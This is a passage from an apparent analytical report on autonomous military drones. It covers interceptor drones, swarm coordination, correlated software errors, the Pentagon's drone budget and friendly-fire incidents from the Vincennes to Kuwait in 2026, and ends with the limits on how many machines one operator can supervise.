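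Because missiles are expensive, Ukraine uses interceptor drones, small, fast aircraft that cost a few thousand dollars each and ram a Shahed or explode beside it. In July 2025, President Volodymyr Zelensky set a target of at least 1,000 interceptors a day. The Ukrainian commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, reported that interceptors made about 6,300 flights in February 2026 and destroyed more than 1,500 drones, or roughly one for every four flights. Makers have claimed success rates well above half, but they may not count flights in which the pilot never found a target.

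Even if only one interceptor drone in four succeeds, stopping an attacker this way costs much less than firing a Patriot missile. In Hughes's terms, interceptor drones raise the number of attackers that a defender can afford to stop. But most interceptor drones also need a pilot, so a large raid leaves the defender short of pilots too, with less time than the attacker has to find more.

### Many drones are not yet a swarm

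Strictly speaking, the members of a swarm exchange information and divide the work among themselves, but news reports often use the word for any large group of drones. The Shaheds in the September raid mostly flew routes programmed before launch, and if one crashed, the others did not change course.

In a swarm, a drone that detects a missile launcher can radio the launcher's position to the others. The drones then compare their distance from the target, remaining battery and warheads, and the best suited one attacks while the rest keep searching. If it crashes, the next best takes over. Without this coordination, ten drones might all attack the same launcher and leave another one behind it untouched.

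A swarm depends on links between its members, and an enemy can jam these too, though less easily. If the transmitters are equally powerful, the signal a drone receives from a neighbour 200 metres away is about six times as strong as the signal from a jammer 500 metres away.

Swarming makes it harder to reconstruct afterwards what a human chose. With separate drones, an officer can list which drone is to attack which target, and an investigator can read the list. A swarm assigns and reassigns targets among its drones in flight. The officer who approved the group of drones and its task may not know why one of them left the road and attacked a barn.

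Coordinated groups in combat have been small so far. Press accounts in 2025 described groups of about three to eight drones using software by Swarmer, a Ukrainian company. In January 2026 the Pentagon started a $100 million prize competition for swarms that take spoken orders. According to a Guardian report relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, Olaf Hichwa, a co-founder of the American drone maker Neros, warned that the Pentagon sometimes buys what looks good in a demonstration, and gave swarm displays for generals as an example. Hichwa sells drones himself, but his warning is fair because swarms are much easier to demonstrate than to use against an enemy who jams their signals.

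### What numbers do to mistakes

If a commander sends out 200 drones and each has a 2 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target, on average four will do so. How these errors are distributed depends on why the drones go wrong.

If the drones' errors have separate causes, such as a dirty lens on one and an odd shadow near another, the errors are independent. With a 2 per cent chance of error for each drone, the chance that all 200 avoid a wrong attack is 0.98 to the power of 200, or just under 2 per cent. At least one wrong attack is therefore about 98 per cent likely. An officer who would accept the risk of using one drone can know beforehand that using 200 is nearly certain to cause a wrong attack.

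But the drones may all run the same software. Suppose it works properly except in one condition, perhaps fresh snow that makes tractors look like armoured vehicles, and the chance of that condition on a given day is 2 per cent. All 200 drones would then make mistakes on those rare days, and none would on the others.

| 200 drones, 2% risk | Chance of no wrong attack | If something goes wrong | Average number of wrong attacks |
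|---|---|---|---|
| Each drone errs independently | 2% | Usually one to eight | 4 |
| One program, one shared weakness | 98% | 200 | 4 |
| Two programs, 100 drones each, with unrelated weaknesses | 96% | Usually 100 | 4 |

The average is the same in every row, so knowing the average error rate gives a commander very little idea of what she is risking. She may also draw the wrong lesson from experience. With a shared weakness, she has an even chance of carrying out 34 attacks without a mistake, and by then she will probably trust the software. Using two different programs halves the size of the usual disaster but makes a disaster almost twice as likely. Sending twenty drones first and checking what they hit would limit the damage more reliably, but it would give up the surprise and saturation that were the reason for sending 200.

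Real drones fall somewhere between these cases, and an enemy can push them towards the worst one. The 2 per cent in the example is the chance of snow. An enemy who learns which pattern fools the software can paint it on roofs and vehicles wherever he likes, and 2 per cent is then no longer a valid estimate of the chance of failure.

### From Replicator to the Autonomous Warfare Command

The American effort to buy drones in large numbers began with Replicator, a program that Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced in August 2023. She wanted several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The Pentagon called them "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose. By the deadline it had received only hundreds, according to press reports.

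The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) then took over Replicator. An official called DAWG a "pathfinder" that tests drones and control software alongside the companies that make them (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, 2026). In July 2026, Hegseth ordered another layer of management, a single official for unmanned systems who reports directly to the top of the department (Williams, *Under new management*, 2026).

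Project Agincourt, which Hegseth announced together with the new command, is the team that must turn these efforts into the Autonomous Warfare Command. The retired Australian general Mick Ryan (2026) explains that the command will have its own staff, budget, buying powers and career paths, and will support the regional commands that fight wars. A November 30 memo sets a deadline of January 7 for nominating a commander and a date of October 1, 2027, for the command's first working capability, Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The new command needs legislation, but the memo's signatories wrote that the defense secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

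Hegseth chose the name because an English army with longbows beat a larger, armoured French one at Agincourt in 1415. The battle is a slightly odd model for a programme that relies on numbers, since the woods beside the battlefield kept the French from using theirs. The comparison works better for price, and according to the memo the command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange".

A single buyer for all the services should get lower prices and drones that work together, but it may also put the same software into many more drones. That would move American forces towards the second row of the table above. The command could reduce this risk by paying for competing programs, but it would lose some of the savings that justify a single buyer.

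### What the $54 billion request contains

The sums reported in the news differ mostly because they cover different things. The clearest check is the list of budget lines at the end of the Department of War's overview, which assigns $53,599,650,000 to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The table adds the figures from Breaking Defense and from the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

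| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $225.9 million | The group's money in fiscal year 2026 |
| $1 billion | Its 2027 request in the regular budget |
| $53.6 billion | Its 2027 request in a separate spending bill |
| $54.6 billion | The whole 2027 request for the group |
| $74.2 billion | The $53.6 billion plus $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems |

The request is 242 times the 2026 figure, an increase of 24,070 per cent. Antena 3 describes the growth in one sentence as more than a hundredfold, which is true but greatly understates it, and in another as 24 per cent, which should probably be 24,000 per cent. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the increase appears to be the largest one-year rise of any defence programme or office.

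Even the correct percentage exaggerates the change. The department describes the $53.6 billion as a multi-year investment. Spread over five years, the whole request would average about 48 times the 2026 figure per year. The two sums also pay for different things. The 2026 money went to a small testing office, while the new request includes $16.9 billion for unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for defences against them at more than 250 sites, and $13.5 billion for logistics.

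The remaining $8.8 billion bears most directly on human control. Of this, $4.5 billion is for "collaborative autonomy", the software that lets machines work together. It includes tools for "intent-based tasking", which generally means that a person states a goal and the machines work out how to reach it. The other $4.3 billion is for training operators and commanders and for running exercises. The request would spend roughly four times as much on machines as on the people who have to direct them. According to Antena 3, David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, has pointed out that the United States has no military doctrine for using autonomous formations such as swarms.

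Congress will probably approve only a small part of it. The $53.6 billion depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending with a simple majority. By late November 2026, Republicans had little chance left of passing that bill before Democrats take over both chambers in January, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reports that the House committee's regular spending bill gives the group $1 billion. The Senate committee's version adds $3 billion, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

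Even $1 billion would be more than four times the 2026 budget. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the Pentagon would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to protect drone funding. The size of the future force is uncertain, but American policy is fairly clearly moving toward more drones.

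### Chinese programmes

China publishes no comparable budget for drones, so outsiders judge its programmes mostly from displays and state media. The state-owned electronics company CETC flew 119 small fixed-wing drones together in 2017. In 2020 it showed a truck that launches up to 48 attack drones from tubes. The Jiu Tian, a large unmanned aircraft that Chinese media describe as a carrier for a hundred or more small drones, first flew in December 2025. A month later, state television showed a test by a military university and reported that one soldier could supervise more than 200 drones.

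These displays show that the drones can take off and fly in formation, but not how they would perform against jamming or whether the soldier could have noticed one of the 200 heading for the wrong target. American demonstrations leave the same questions unanswered.

China's clearest advantage is in manufacturing. Its companies make most of the world's small commercial drones and many of the motors, batteries and cameras used in other countries' drones. In December 2025 the United States imposed broad bans on Chinese drones and parts, which should make American forces less dependent on a possible enemy but will probably raise the price of each drone at first. In a long war of attrition, the ability to replace 10,000 drones a week may matter more than having the best swarm on the first day.

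## Autonomous systems and crewed forces in the same battle

A force with thousands of drones still has pilots in the air and soldiers on the ground, and its weapons have to avoid hitting them. On an empty sea, a ship's crew can treat almost anything that approaches fast as an enemy, but this becomes dangerous when their own side's jets, helicopters and drones are flying nearby. Armed forces have several ways to tell friend from enemy, and each works less well as the airspace gets more crowded and the fighting gets faster.

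### Telling friend from foe

The main electronic method is identification friend or foe (IFF). A radar crew sends a coded radio question, and a transponder on the other aircraft answers automatically. Western forces change the codes regularly, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly. A missing answer is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with an outdated code, and airliners don't carry the military codes.

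The chance that an aircraft is friendly when it fails to answer an identification signal depends on what else is flying. Suppose 1,000 friendly aircraft pass a missile battery in a week and 2 per cent of them fail to answer, while five enemy aircraft also pass and never answer. Twenty of the 25 silent aircraft are friendly, or four in five. If the enemy sends 180 drones instead of five aircraft, only one silent object in ten is friendly. If 500 friendly drones that are too cheap to carry a military transponder are also flying, the share rises to about three in four, though a silent object looks the same on the crew's screen in all three cases.

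Planners can also reserve flight corridors, which are routes with set heights and times. A crew can then treat an aircraft in the corridor as probably friendly even if every radio has failed. But a pilot with a damaged engine may leave the corridor to take the shortest way home, and an enemy who discovers the corridor can use it too. Planners usually publish corridors in a daily order, which is too slow for a drone unit that changes its plans every twenty minutes.

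The third method is to share tracks. A track is a record of one object's position and movement that a computer builds from repeated radar readings. Link 16, a radio network that the United States and its allies use, passes tracks between ships, aircraft and ground units, so a crew that has identified an aircraft can tell the others. The computers have to work out which reports are about the same object. If a report on a jet flying at 250 metres per second is ten seconds late, it puts the jet 2.5 kilometres behind its real position. This hardly matters if nothing else is nearby, but if four other aircraft are within that distance, the computer may attach the "friendly" label to the wrong one.

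### Separate routes, handovers and lost links

Aircraft on the same side also have to avoid each other. Ten aircraft form 45 pairs that could collide, while a hundred form 4,950. Planners therefore divide the air into blocks by height, area and time, and give each block to one user. This is hardest in the lowest few hundred metres, where small drones, helicopters and artillery shells all need room. A commander can ground her drones while a helicopter passes, but that gives the enemy a break from them, and she may be tempted to keep them flying when the fighting gets faster.

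Control of a drone may also pass between units during a flight, for example from the crew that launched it to a crew nearer the front. The second crew needs both the controls and what the first crew knows, such as that a friendly patrol has just entered a wood. In a careful handover, both crews confirm who is in charge and note the time, but in a hurried one the link may drop halfway and each crew may believe the other has control. An investigator then can't clearly establish who could have stopped an attack.

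A drone that loses its link to its operators follows instructions people gave it earlier. It may circle until the signal returns, fly home, land or carry on with its task. In August 2010 a Fire Scout, an unmanned US Navy helicopter, lost its link over Maryland. A software fault stopped it from turning back as planned, and it strayed into the restricted airspace around Washington before operators regained control from another ground station. A year earlier, operators had lost control of an armed American Reaper over northern Afghanistan, and an American F-15E shot it down before it could leave the country.

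In each of those cases, people had only one aircraft to deal with and enough time to do it. A jammer might cut the links to a hundred drones at once. If they all have instructions to fly home at the same height, they will reach their own side's air defences together, from the enemy's direction, and their operators will not know exactly where they are. Planners can give them different heights and routes and warn the batteries below, but this is easier for ten drones than for a hundred from five different units.

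An armed drone also needs a rule about its target. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned aircraft from choosing new targets after losing contact. The limit is sensible, but it would not stop a drone from bombing a bridge that friendly tanks reached after the operator marked it.

### Two aircraft shot down by Patriot in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, according to the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. The board's January 2005 report noted that with up to sixty batteries in the region, radars could observe friendly aircraft millions of times. If they made two million observations and the software got one in a million wrong, there would be two errors, which is the number of friendly aircraft Patriot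 shot down.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on March 23. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. According to the British board of inquiry, the criteria for this class were broad because they covered missiles worldwide rather than the few that Iraq might have. The Tornado did not answer the IFF signal, probably because of an electrical fault. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider air picture. They had about a minute to act, believed a missile was heading for their own radar, and fired, killing both airmen.

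The inquiry found that the crew had followed their rules, and that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Their training had focused on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms.

On April 2, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the screens showed a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, explains that commanders had kept launchers on standby to prevent another accident. When the supposed missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The battery was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. If this account is right, the officer took a deliberate step before the launch but may have meant only to prepare for one.

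The Defense Science Board found that IFF had worked badly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that Patriot crews shared too little information with other units. Its third criticism was that the battery's procedures were largely automatic and crews were trained to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack but not with many friendly aircraft overhead, and the board wanted operators to have more control.

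John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the US Army's study of the human side of these accidents, was less confident that this would be enough. He argued that the army had automated one task after another without considering what work remained for the crews, and had trained them mainly in routine drills. Soldiers who have learned to follow the software have little basis for overruling it, even with the authority to do so. The board's remedy can therefore work only if the army gives operators both the time and the expertise to disagree with the software. No member of either crew is publicly known to have been punished.

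### The Vincennes in 1988

Hawley was concerned that people trust machines too much. On July 3, 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes had correct data from their Aegis system but believed something else. They were fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner Iran Air 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Aegis recorded an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian code, but sailors told the captain that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

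The captain had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. He made the decision himself, and all 290 people aboard the airliner died. The navy's inquiry put much of the error down to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack. The crew's task was also harder because the main displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing, so sailors had to compare successive height readings themselves. A later explanation is that the network had reassigned the airliner's original track number to an American aircraft that was descending far away. Anyone who typed in the old number would have read the wrong aircraft's height.

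The navy punished nobody. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability or making an official finding of who was to blame.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Aegis and IFF had improved greatly by the night the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American jets. The navy's investigation shows that the causes went back weeks. The cruiser had operated with the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts on only seven of the 45 days before the accident, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. It rejoined them in the Red Sea three days before the accident and took charge of the group's air defence. Its crew took no part in planning the group's first strike on the Houthis in Yemen, on December 21.

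The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. Link 16 had failed repeatedly on the cruiser in the preceding days and hours, and IFF was working only intermittently. A radar plane overhead had trouble with its radar. The cruiser also had to limit its main radar while its helicopter landed, and restored full coverage only shortly before the shots.

Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, puts the two launches between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. UTC on December 21, when it was already December 22 in the Red Sea. The first target was an F/A-18 that had been refuelling other jets and was about to land on the carrier. Its two crew members saw a missile rise from the cruiser and assumed it was meant for a Houthi weapon. When it turned towards them, they ejected, and the missile destroyed their jet.

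About a minute later, the crew of a second F/A-18 saw another missile turn towards them. The pilot accelerated and told his colleague to wait one more second before ejecting. By then the missile's motor had burned out, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them. They landed safely. The navy calls "Bittersweet" to warn of suspected friendly fire, but Seck reports that commanders saw the danger too late for the call to help. According to TWZ, the crew firing the missiles either ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

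The cruiser's crew had mistaken the first jet for a cruise missile. A jet that is about to land flies low towards the ships, as a missile might, so its movement alone was poor evidence of what it was. IFF should have identified it as friendly, but the system was not working. The sailors on watch did not know this, so the missing reply looked like evidence of an enemy even though it was meaningless.

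The investigators still held the captain responsible. They concluded that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and that he could have understood and reduced both the equipment and training problems. According to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*, they called the decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also wrote that people at several levels could have prevented it. In the short summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the navy blames poor joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" (sailors speaking up when they see a mistake) and poor cohesion, but does not mention the faulty equipment.

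That omission affects how much blame the captain deserves. A navy officer told reporters that the IFF software fault existed across the fleet, and the navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis. The captain was responsible for knowing the condition of his ship, but he could hardly allow for a failure that his watch team had not noticed. However, the crew could have compared the track with the carrier's landing schedule or asked the carrier directly, neither of which depends on IFF.

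TWZ reports that the navy relieved the captain a little more than a month later, though "relieved" can also describe a routine change of command. A senior officer said that the penalties ranged from retraining to proceedings under military law, but the navy has not published who received which penalty. "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world," he told reporters. People inside the navy may have answered for the mistake, but outsiders cannot judge whether the penalties were fair.

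### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

Three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait just after seven in the morning on March 2, 2026. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which directs American forces in the Middle East, announced the same day in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake during Iranian attacks. Many people assumed this meant a missile battery on the ground, perhaps a Patriot.

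Two days later the Wall Street Journal reported that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles at the American jets. The Aviationist reports that, according to one official, this happened soon after Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. CENTCOM's statement may have been correct, since fighters can be part of a country's air defences, but the phrase misled the public about what had probably happened.

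A pilot who receives no IFF answer is supposed to fly closer and look. Even an aircraft that does not answer is not a legitimate target unless it shows hostile intent, a former US fighter pilot said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. Unconfirmed videos seem to show the Kuwaiti jet firing from close enough to see its target. A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) that he could imagine one accidental launch, but not three. He suggested that a ground controller might have told the Kuwaiti pilot to expect an enemy, though he found even that hard to believe. The drone strike on Port Shuaiba the day before had put Kuwaiti forces on edge.

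People can misidentify an aircraft even when they see it themselves. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing 26 people.

The United States had announced an investigation, but no result was public by early October 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on October 5, still cited only CENTCOM's report of friendly fire. Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) notes that the service works from open sources. A classified inquiry may therefore have reached a conclusion. The public record does not show what the pilot saw on his screen, what a controller told him, or whether he has been punished.

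### Why another person is not always the answer

| Case | What the equipment showed | What the crew believed | Time available | Who decided | Who answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner, 1988 | Climbing aircraft with a civilian code | Descending fighter | About 3 min 40 s | Ship's captain | Nobody punished; the US paid compensation |
| Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radiation missile, no IFF reply | Missile aimed at their radar | About 1 min | Patriot crew | No known punishment |
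| F/A-18, 2003 | Ballistic missile | Ballistic missile | Very little | An officer readied the launchers and the battery fired automatically | No known punishment |
| F/A-18s, 2024 | Approaching object, faulty IFF | Cruise missile | Unclear; two launches about a minute apart | Ship's captain | Captain blamed; penalties secret |
| F-15Es, 2026 | Not public | Not public | Not public | Reportedly a Kuwaiti pilot | No published result |

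Machines misled people in only some of these cases, so giving people more control is not an obvious remedy for all of them. More control might have saved the Tornado if the Patriot crew had also had a working link to other units. Without that link, another officer in the cabin would have seen the same wrong label. In the second Patriot accident, clearly separating "get ready" from "fire" would probably have helped more than adding another person.

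On the Vincennes, by contrast, the equipment had the aircraft's height right and people got it wrong. Whether Aegis would have done better alone would have depended on the rules its crew had written. A rule to fire only on descending aircraft would have spared the airliner, but a rule to fire on anything that approached from Iran without a friendly military signal might not have. On the Gettysburg, both equipment and people failed, and automatic fire based on the same missing IFF signal could have produced the same result.

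The most useful check in these cases would have been information from a source that did not share the original fault. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed another unit's view of the sky, the captain of the Vincennes needed someone to read out successive altitudes from the correct track, and the Gettysburg's crew needed the carrier to confirm where its jets were. A second person helps if they bring independent information of this kind, and a second computer might too.

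If checking with the carrier takes ten seconds, a crew with seventy seconds to deal with a slow cruise missile has time to ask, but a crew with eleven seconds to deal with a fast one almost certainly doesn't. Waiting can also kill people, as it did on the USS Stark in 1987, so a rule that always favours holding fire would only replace one kind of accident with another. When there is no time to ask, commanders have to keep friendly aircraft out of danger in advance, for instance by routing returning jets around the area where the ship may fire automatically.

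### Crewed aircraft with uncrewed partners

Crewed and autonomous forces will fight together more often if air forces carry out their plans for uncrewed jets that fly with fighters. The US Air Force calls its version Collaborative Combat Aircraft and has spoken of buying around 1,000. General Atomics' YFQ-42A made its first flight in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October. Australia has the Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat, Turkey has the Kızılelma, and China has shown a stealthy drone flying beside its J-20 fighter.

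In the usual plan, the uncrewed jet takes the more dangerous position. It can fly ahead with its radar on, carry extra missiles, jam enemy radars or act as a decoy, while the fighter stays further back and avoids transmitting. The uncrewed jet's software steers, keeps formation and avoids collisions. A person gives it tasks, such as "patrol this area" or "follow that aircraft", and the US Air Force says a person will also decide when it uses weapons.

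The person who authorises an attack does not have to be the fighter pilot. In December 2025 an MQ-28 shot down a jet-powered target drone over the Woomera test range in Australia. In Boeing's account, an operator aboard an E-7A, a large radar plane, took control of the MQ-28 after take-off. The crew of an F/A-18 flying with it found the target and shared the track with the other two aircraft. The MQ-28 moved into position, the E-7A crew authorised the attack, and the MQ-28 fired. There was a human in the loop, but finding the target and approving the shot were split between two crews.

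The advantage of this arrangement is that the radar plane's crew don't have to fly a fighter at the same time and can see much more of the sky. But if they approve a track that comes only from the fighter, their approval does not check whether the fighter's crew identified it correctly. The E-7A's own radar could provide that check if its operator has time to compare its data with the fighter's. If the missile hits a friendly jet, an investigator will need to know who identified the target, who controlled the MQ-28 and what the person who approved the shot could see.

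Other trials tested parts of the same chain. In a US Air Force test in 2025, the pilots of an F-16 and an F-15E each directed two XQ-58A drones. That October, an F-22 pilot used a cockpit tablet to direct an MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone. In November, a Kızılelma destroyed a jet-powered target with a radar-guided missile while F-16s flew nearby. In February 2026, the American programme moved on to software from other companies. Collins Aerospace's software directed the YFQ-42A, and Shield AI's was being installed in the YFQ-44A.

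These results show that crewed and uncrewed aircraft can exchange tasks and tracks, and that an uncrewed jet can hit a moving aircraft. Most come from manufacturers and air forces, which have reasons to publicise successes. Identification is also easier on a test range, because everyone knows which aircraft is the target. The crews in the Red Sea and Kuwait, by contrast, had friendly jets and enemy drones in the air at the same time, and at least one crew did not notice that its equipment had failed.

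Uncrewed jets also have to return past their own side's air defences. They have no pilot to see a missile turn towards them or call on the radio, and shooting one down costs money rather than a life. A ship's officer who expects most returning aircraft to be uncrewed might reasonably fire sooner at one that does not answer. That would increase the risk to any pilot whose transponder had failed.

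## How many machines one person can supervise

In the US Air Force's 2025 test, each fighter pilot directed two drones, while Chinese state television has credited one soldier with supervising more than 200. Both figures could be right, because the number depends on how long a supervisor can leave each machine alone, how long each intervention takes, and how much she has to know about what each machine is doing.

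### Neglect time and interaction time

The usual way to estimate the number comes from two computer scientists, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. Neglect time is how long a machine goes on performing acceptably after a person last paid attention to it. Interaction time is how long one intervention takes, including the time the person needs to work out what is wrong. Together they give the fan-out, which is the number of machines one person can supervise without neglecting any of them:

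fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can patrol for 285 seconds before it needs a new instruction, and giving the instruction takes 15 seconds. While the first drone is patrolling, the supervisor has time to instruct 19 others, so the fan-out is 20. But supervising 20 drones would keep her busy every second. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) reports that several studies have found people perform much worse once they are busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Each drone takes up 15 seconds in every 300, or 5 per cent of her time, so she should supervise no more than 14.

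If the enemy then starts jamming, the drones may get into difficulty after 120 seconds instead of 285, and each problem may take 30 seconds to sort out. The fan-out then falls to five. If she already has 14 drones in the air, they need 2.8 times as much attention as one person can give. Jamming is usually strongest near the target, so her workload peaks when the drones are about to attack and her judgement matters most.

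Olsen and Goodrich expected neglect time to vary in this way. In their example, a simple robot drives in a straight line and stops when it meets a tree or a rock, so the same robot needs help more often where there are more obstacles. They also noticed that a designer can lengthen the neglect time just by making the robot slower, but then it takes longer to arrive. A claim that one person can supervise 20 drones therefore means little unless we also know what the drones were doing and in what conditions.

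### Machines that wait for help

The formula assumes that the supervisor turns to each machine as soon as it needs her. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, and her colleague Paul Mitchell corrected it by adding the time that machines spend waiting:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

The table applies both versions to the example, assuming that each drone waits as long as an intervention takes. Results are rounded down to whole drones.

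| Conditions | Neglect time | Interaction time | Fan-out | Fan-out with waiting | Limit if she is busy 70% of the time, without waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 285 s | 15 s | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| Jamming | 120 s | 30 s | 5 | 3 | 3 |

A machine may wait because its supervisor is busy with another one, or because she has not noticed that it needs attention. Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of delay in a simulation. Twelve people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four armed drones attacking enemy air defences. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and one with thirteen. Three people used each of the four versions of the software. The most automatic version armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

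Drones waited an average of 264 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed they needed attention, and 35 seconds in a queue while the operator dealt with other drones. Some operators forgot to fire and left a drone circling over its target, and others let one fly into a danger area without trying to redirect it. When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting time in their formula, the number of drones it predicted one person could supervise fell by 36 per cent with the most automated software and by up to 67 per cent with the other versions.

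One of the helpful versions warned people about busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge that the comparison between versions is weak, with only three people per version, but people lost track of drones even when they had only four.

Cummings and Mitchell intended their formula as an upper limit rather than a prediction. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) propose a new model that they say is more accurate than the usual ones based on neglect time. The paper's four authors include Goodrich, so at least one of the people behind the original formula thinks it needs improving.

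### Approving attacks, vetoing them or commanding the group

A supervisor's limit also depends on what she has to do. Imagine that she has thirty armed drones searching a road for enemy vehicles.

She could approve each attack. A drone that finds a vehicle sends her a picture and circles until she answers. If each answer takes 20 seconds and all thirty drones send pictures at once, she answers the last one after ten minutes, by which time the vehicle may have gone. The advantage is that she knows which vehicle each drone selected, what it looked like and when she approved the attack. She may still decide badly if she is in a hurry.

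She could instead step in only when she objects, as people did with the most automatic software in the simulation. A drone announces its attack and goes ahead after 30 seconds unless she vetoes it. This works well when attacks are rare, but if ten drones announce attacks in the same half minute, she has three seconds for each. She will remember the attacks she stopped, but may know nothing about the others except that they appeared on her screen. An investigator couldn't tell from a log of her vetoes whether she examined the other attacks and agreed with them or never saw them.

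Her remaining option is to command the group as a whole. She tells the drones to stop military vehicles heading west before dark and to stay out of the village, and the software divides up the work. Giving these orders takes roughly as long for 300 drones as for 30, so the fan-out formula, which assumes that each machine needs separate attention, no longer gives a useful limit. But although she knows the aim, the area and the restrictions, she may learn about an individual attack only after it has happened.

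Intervening in a swarm is also harder than stopping a single drone. After a new order, a swarm needs time to rearrange itself, and another order given too soon can split it into separate groups. So if a supervisor sees a drone turn towards a village, she may not know whether it is making a mistake or taking a long route to its new position. Waiting a few seconds to find out is often right with a swarm, but it could be disastrous if the drone is armed.

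There is a serious argument for commanding groups anyway. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) object to the demand for "meaningful human control", the principle that people should control force closely enough to be answerable for it. They think it assumes machines with little autonomy and a person who manages every detail. They prefer mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, sets the acceptable risk and lets subordinates work out how to do the job. Armies have worked this way for over a century, with generals leaving subordinates to choose some targets.

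The comparison is weaker for the subordinates. A lieutenant can see that an order no longer makes sense, refuse to fire on an ambulance and explain herself to a court afterwards. Mission command relies on trust and a shared understanding of the problem, and Hepworth and colleagues themselves conclude that machines meet several of its principles only in some contexts. A commander who gives drones the same freedom as a good lieutenant therefore takes a larger risk, even if the order is identical.

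### Trials with one operator and many machines

The best-known field trials were part of OFFSET, a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 2017 to 2021. It aimed to develop swarms of up to 250 small air and ground robots for fighting in cities. In the last trial, at the army base Fort Campbell in November 2021, one commander directed more than 100 robots through a virtual-reality display. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and her colleagues estimated the commander's workload from sensors that recorded heart rate, breathing and other signs of effort. The estimates often exceeded the researchers' threshold for overload, but the commander completed the missions.

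This is good evidence that one trained person can direct a hundred robots, although the team was testing its own system. It is much weaker evidence that the person could have judged a hundred attacks, because printed tags stood in for many of the enemies and bombs. A robot could identify an enemy by reading a tag, whereas on a real street it would have had to distinguish a man with a rifle from a man with a shovel.

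Recent military trials have involved fewer machines but sometimes real weapons. On January 8, 2026, in a Pentagon experiment called Swarm Forge, a leader drone and three attack drones struck three simulated tanks within seconds. Accounts differ on who chose the targets. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) describes the official video, in which a narrator explains that the leader drone would identify what to hit. Auterion, which supplied the software, told the outlet that a human operator designated the targets. Both accounts could be true, since the leader may have found the tanks and the operator confirmed them. But if the operator only confirmed a list, the time available to review it matters a great deal.

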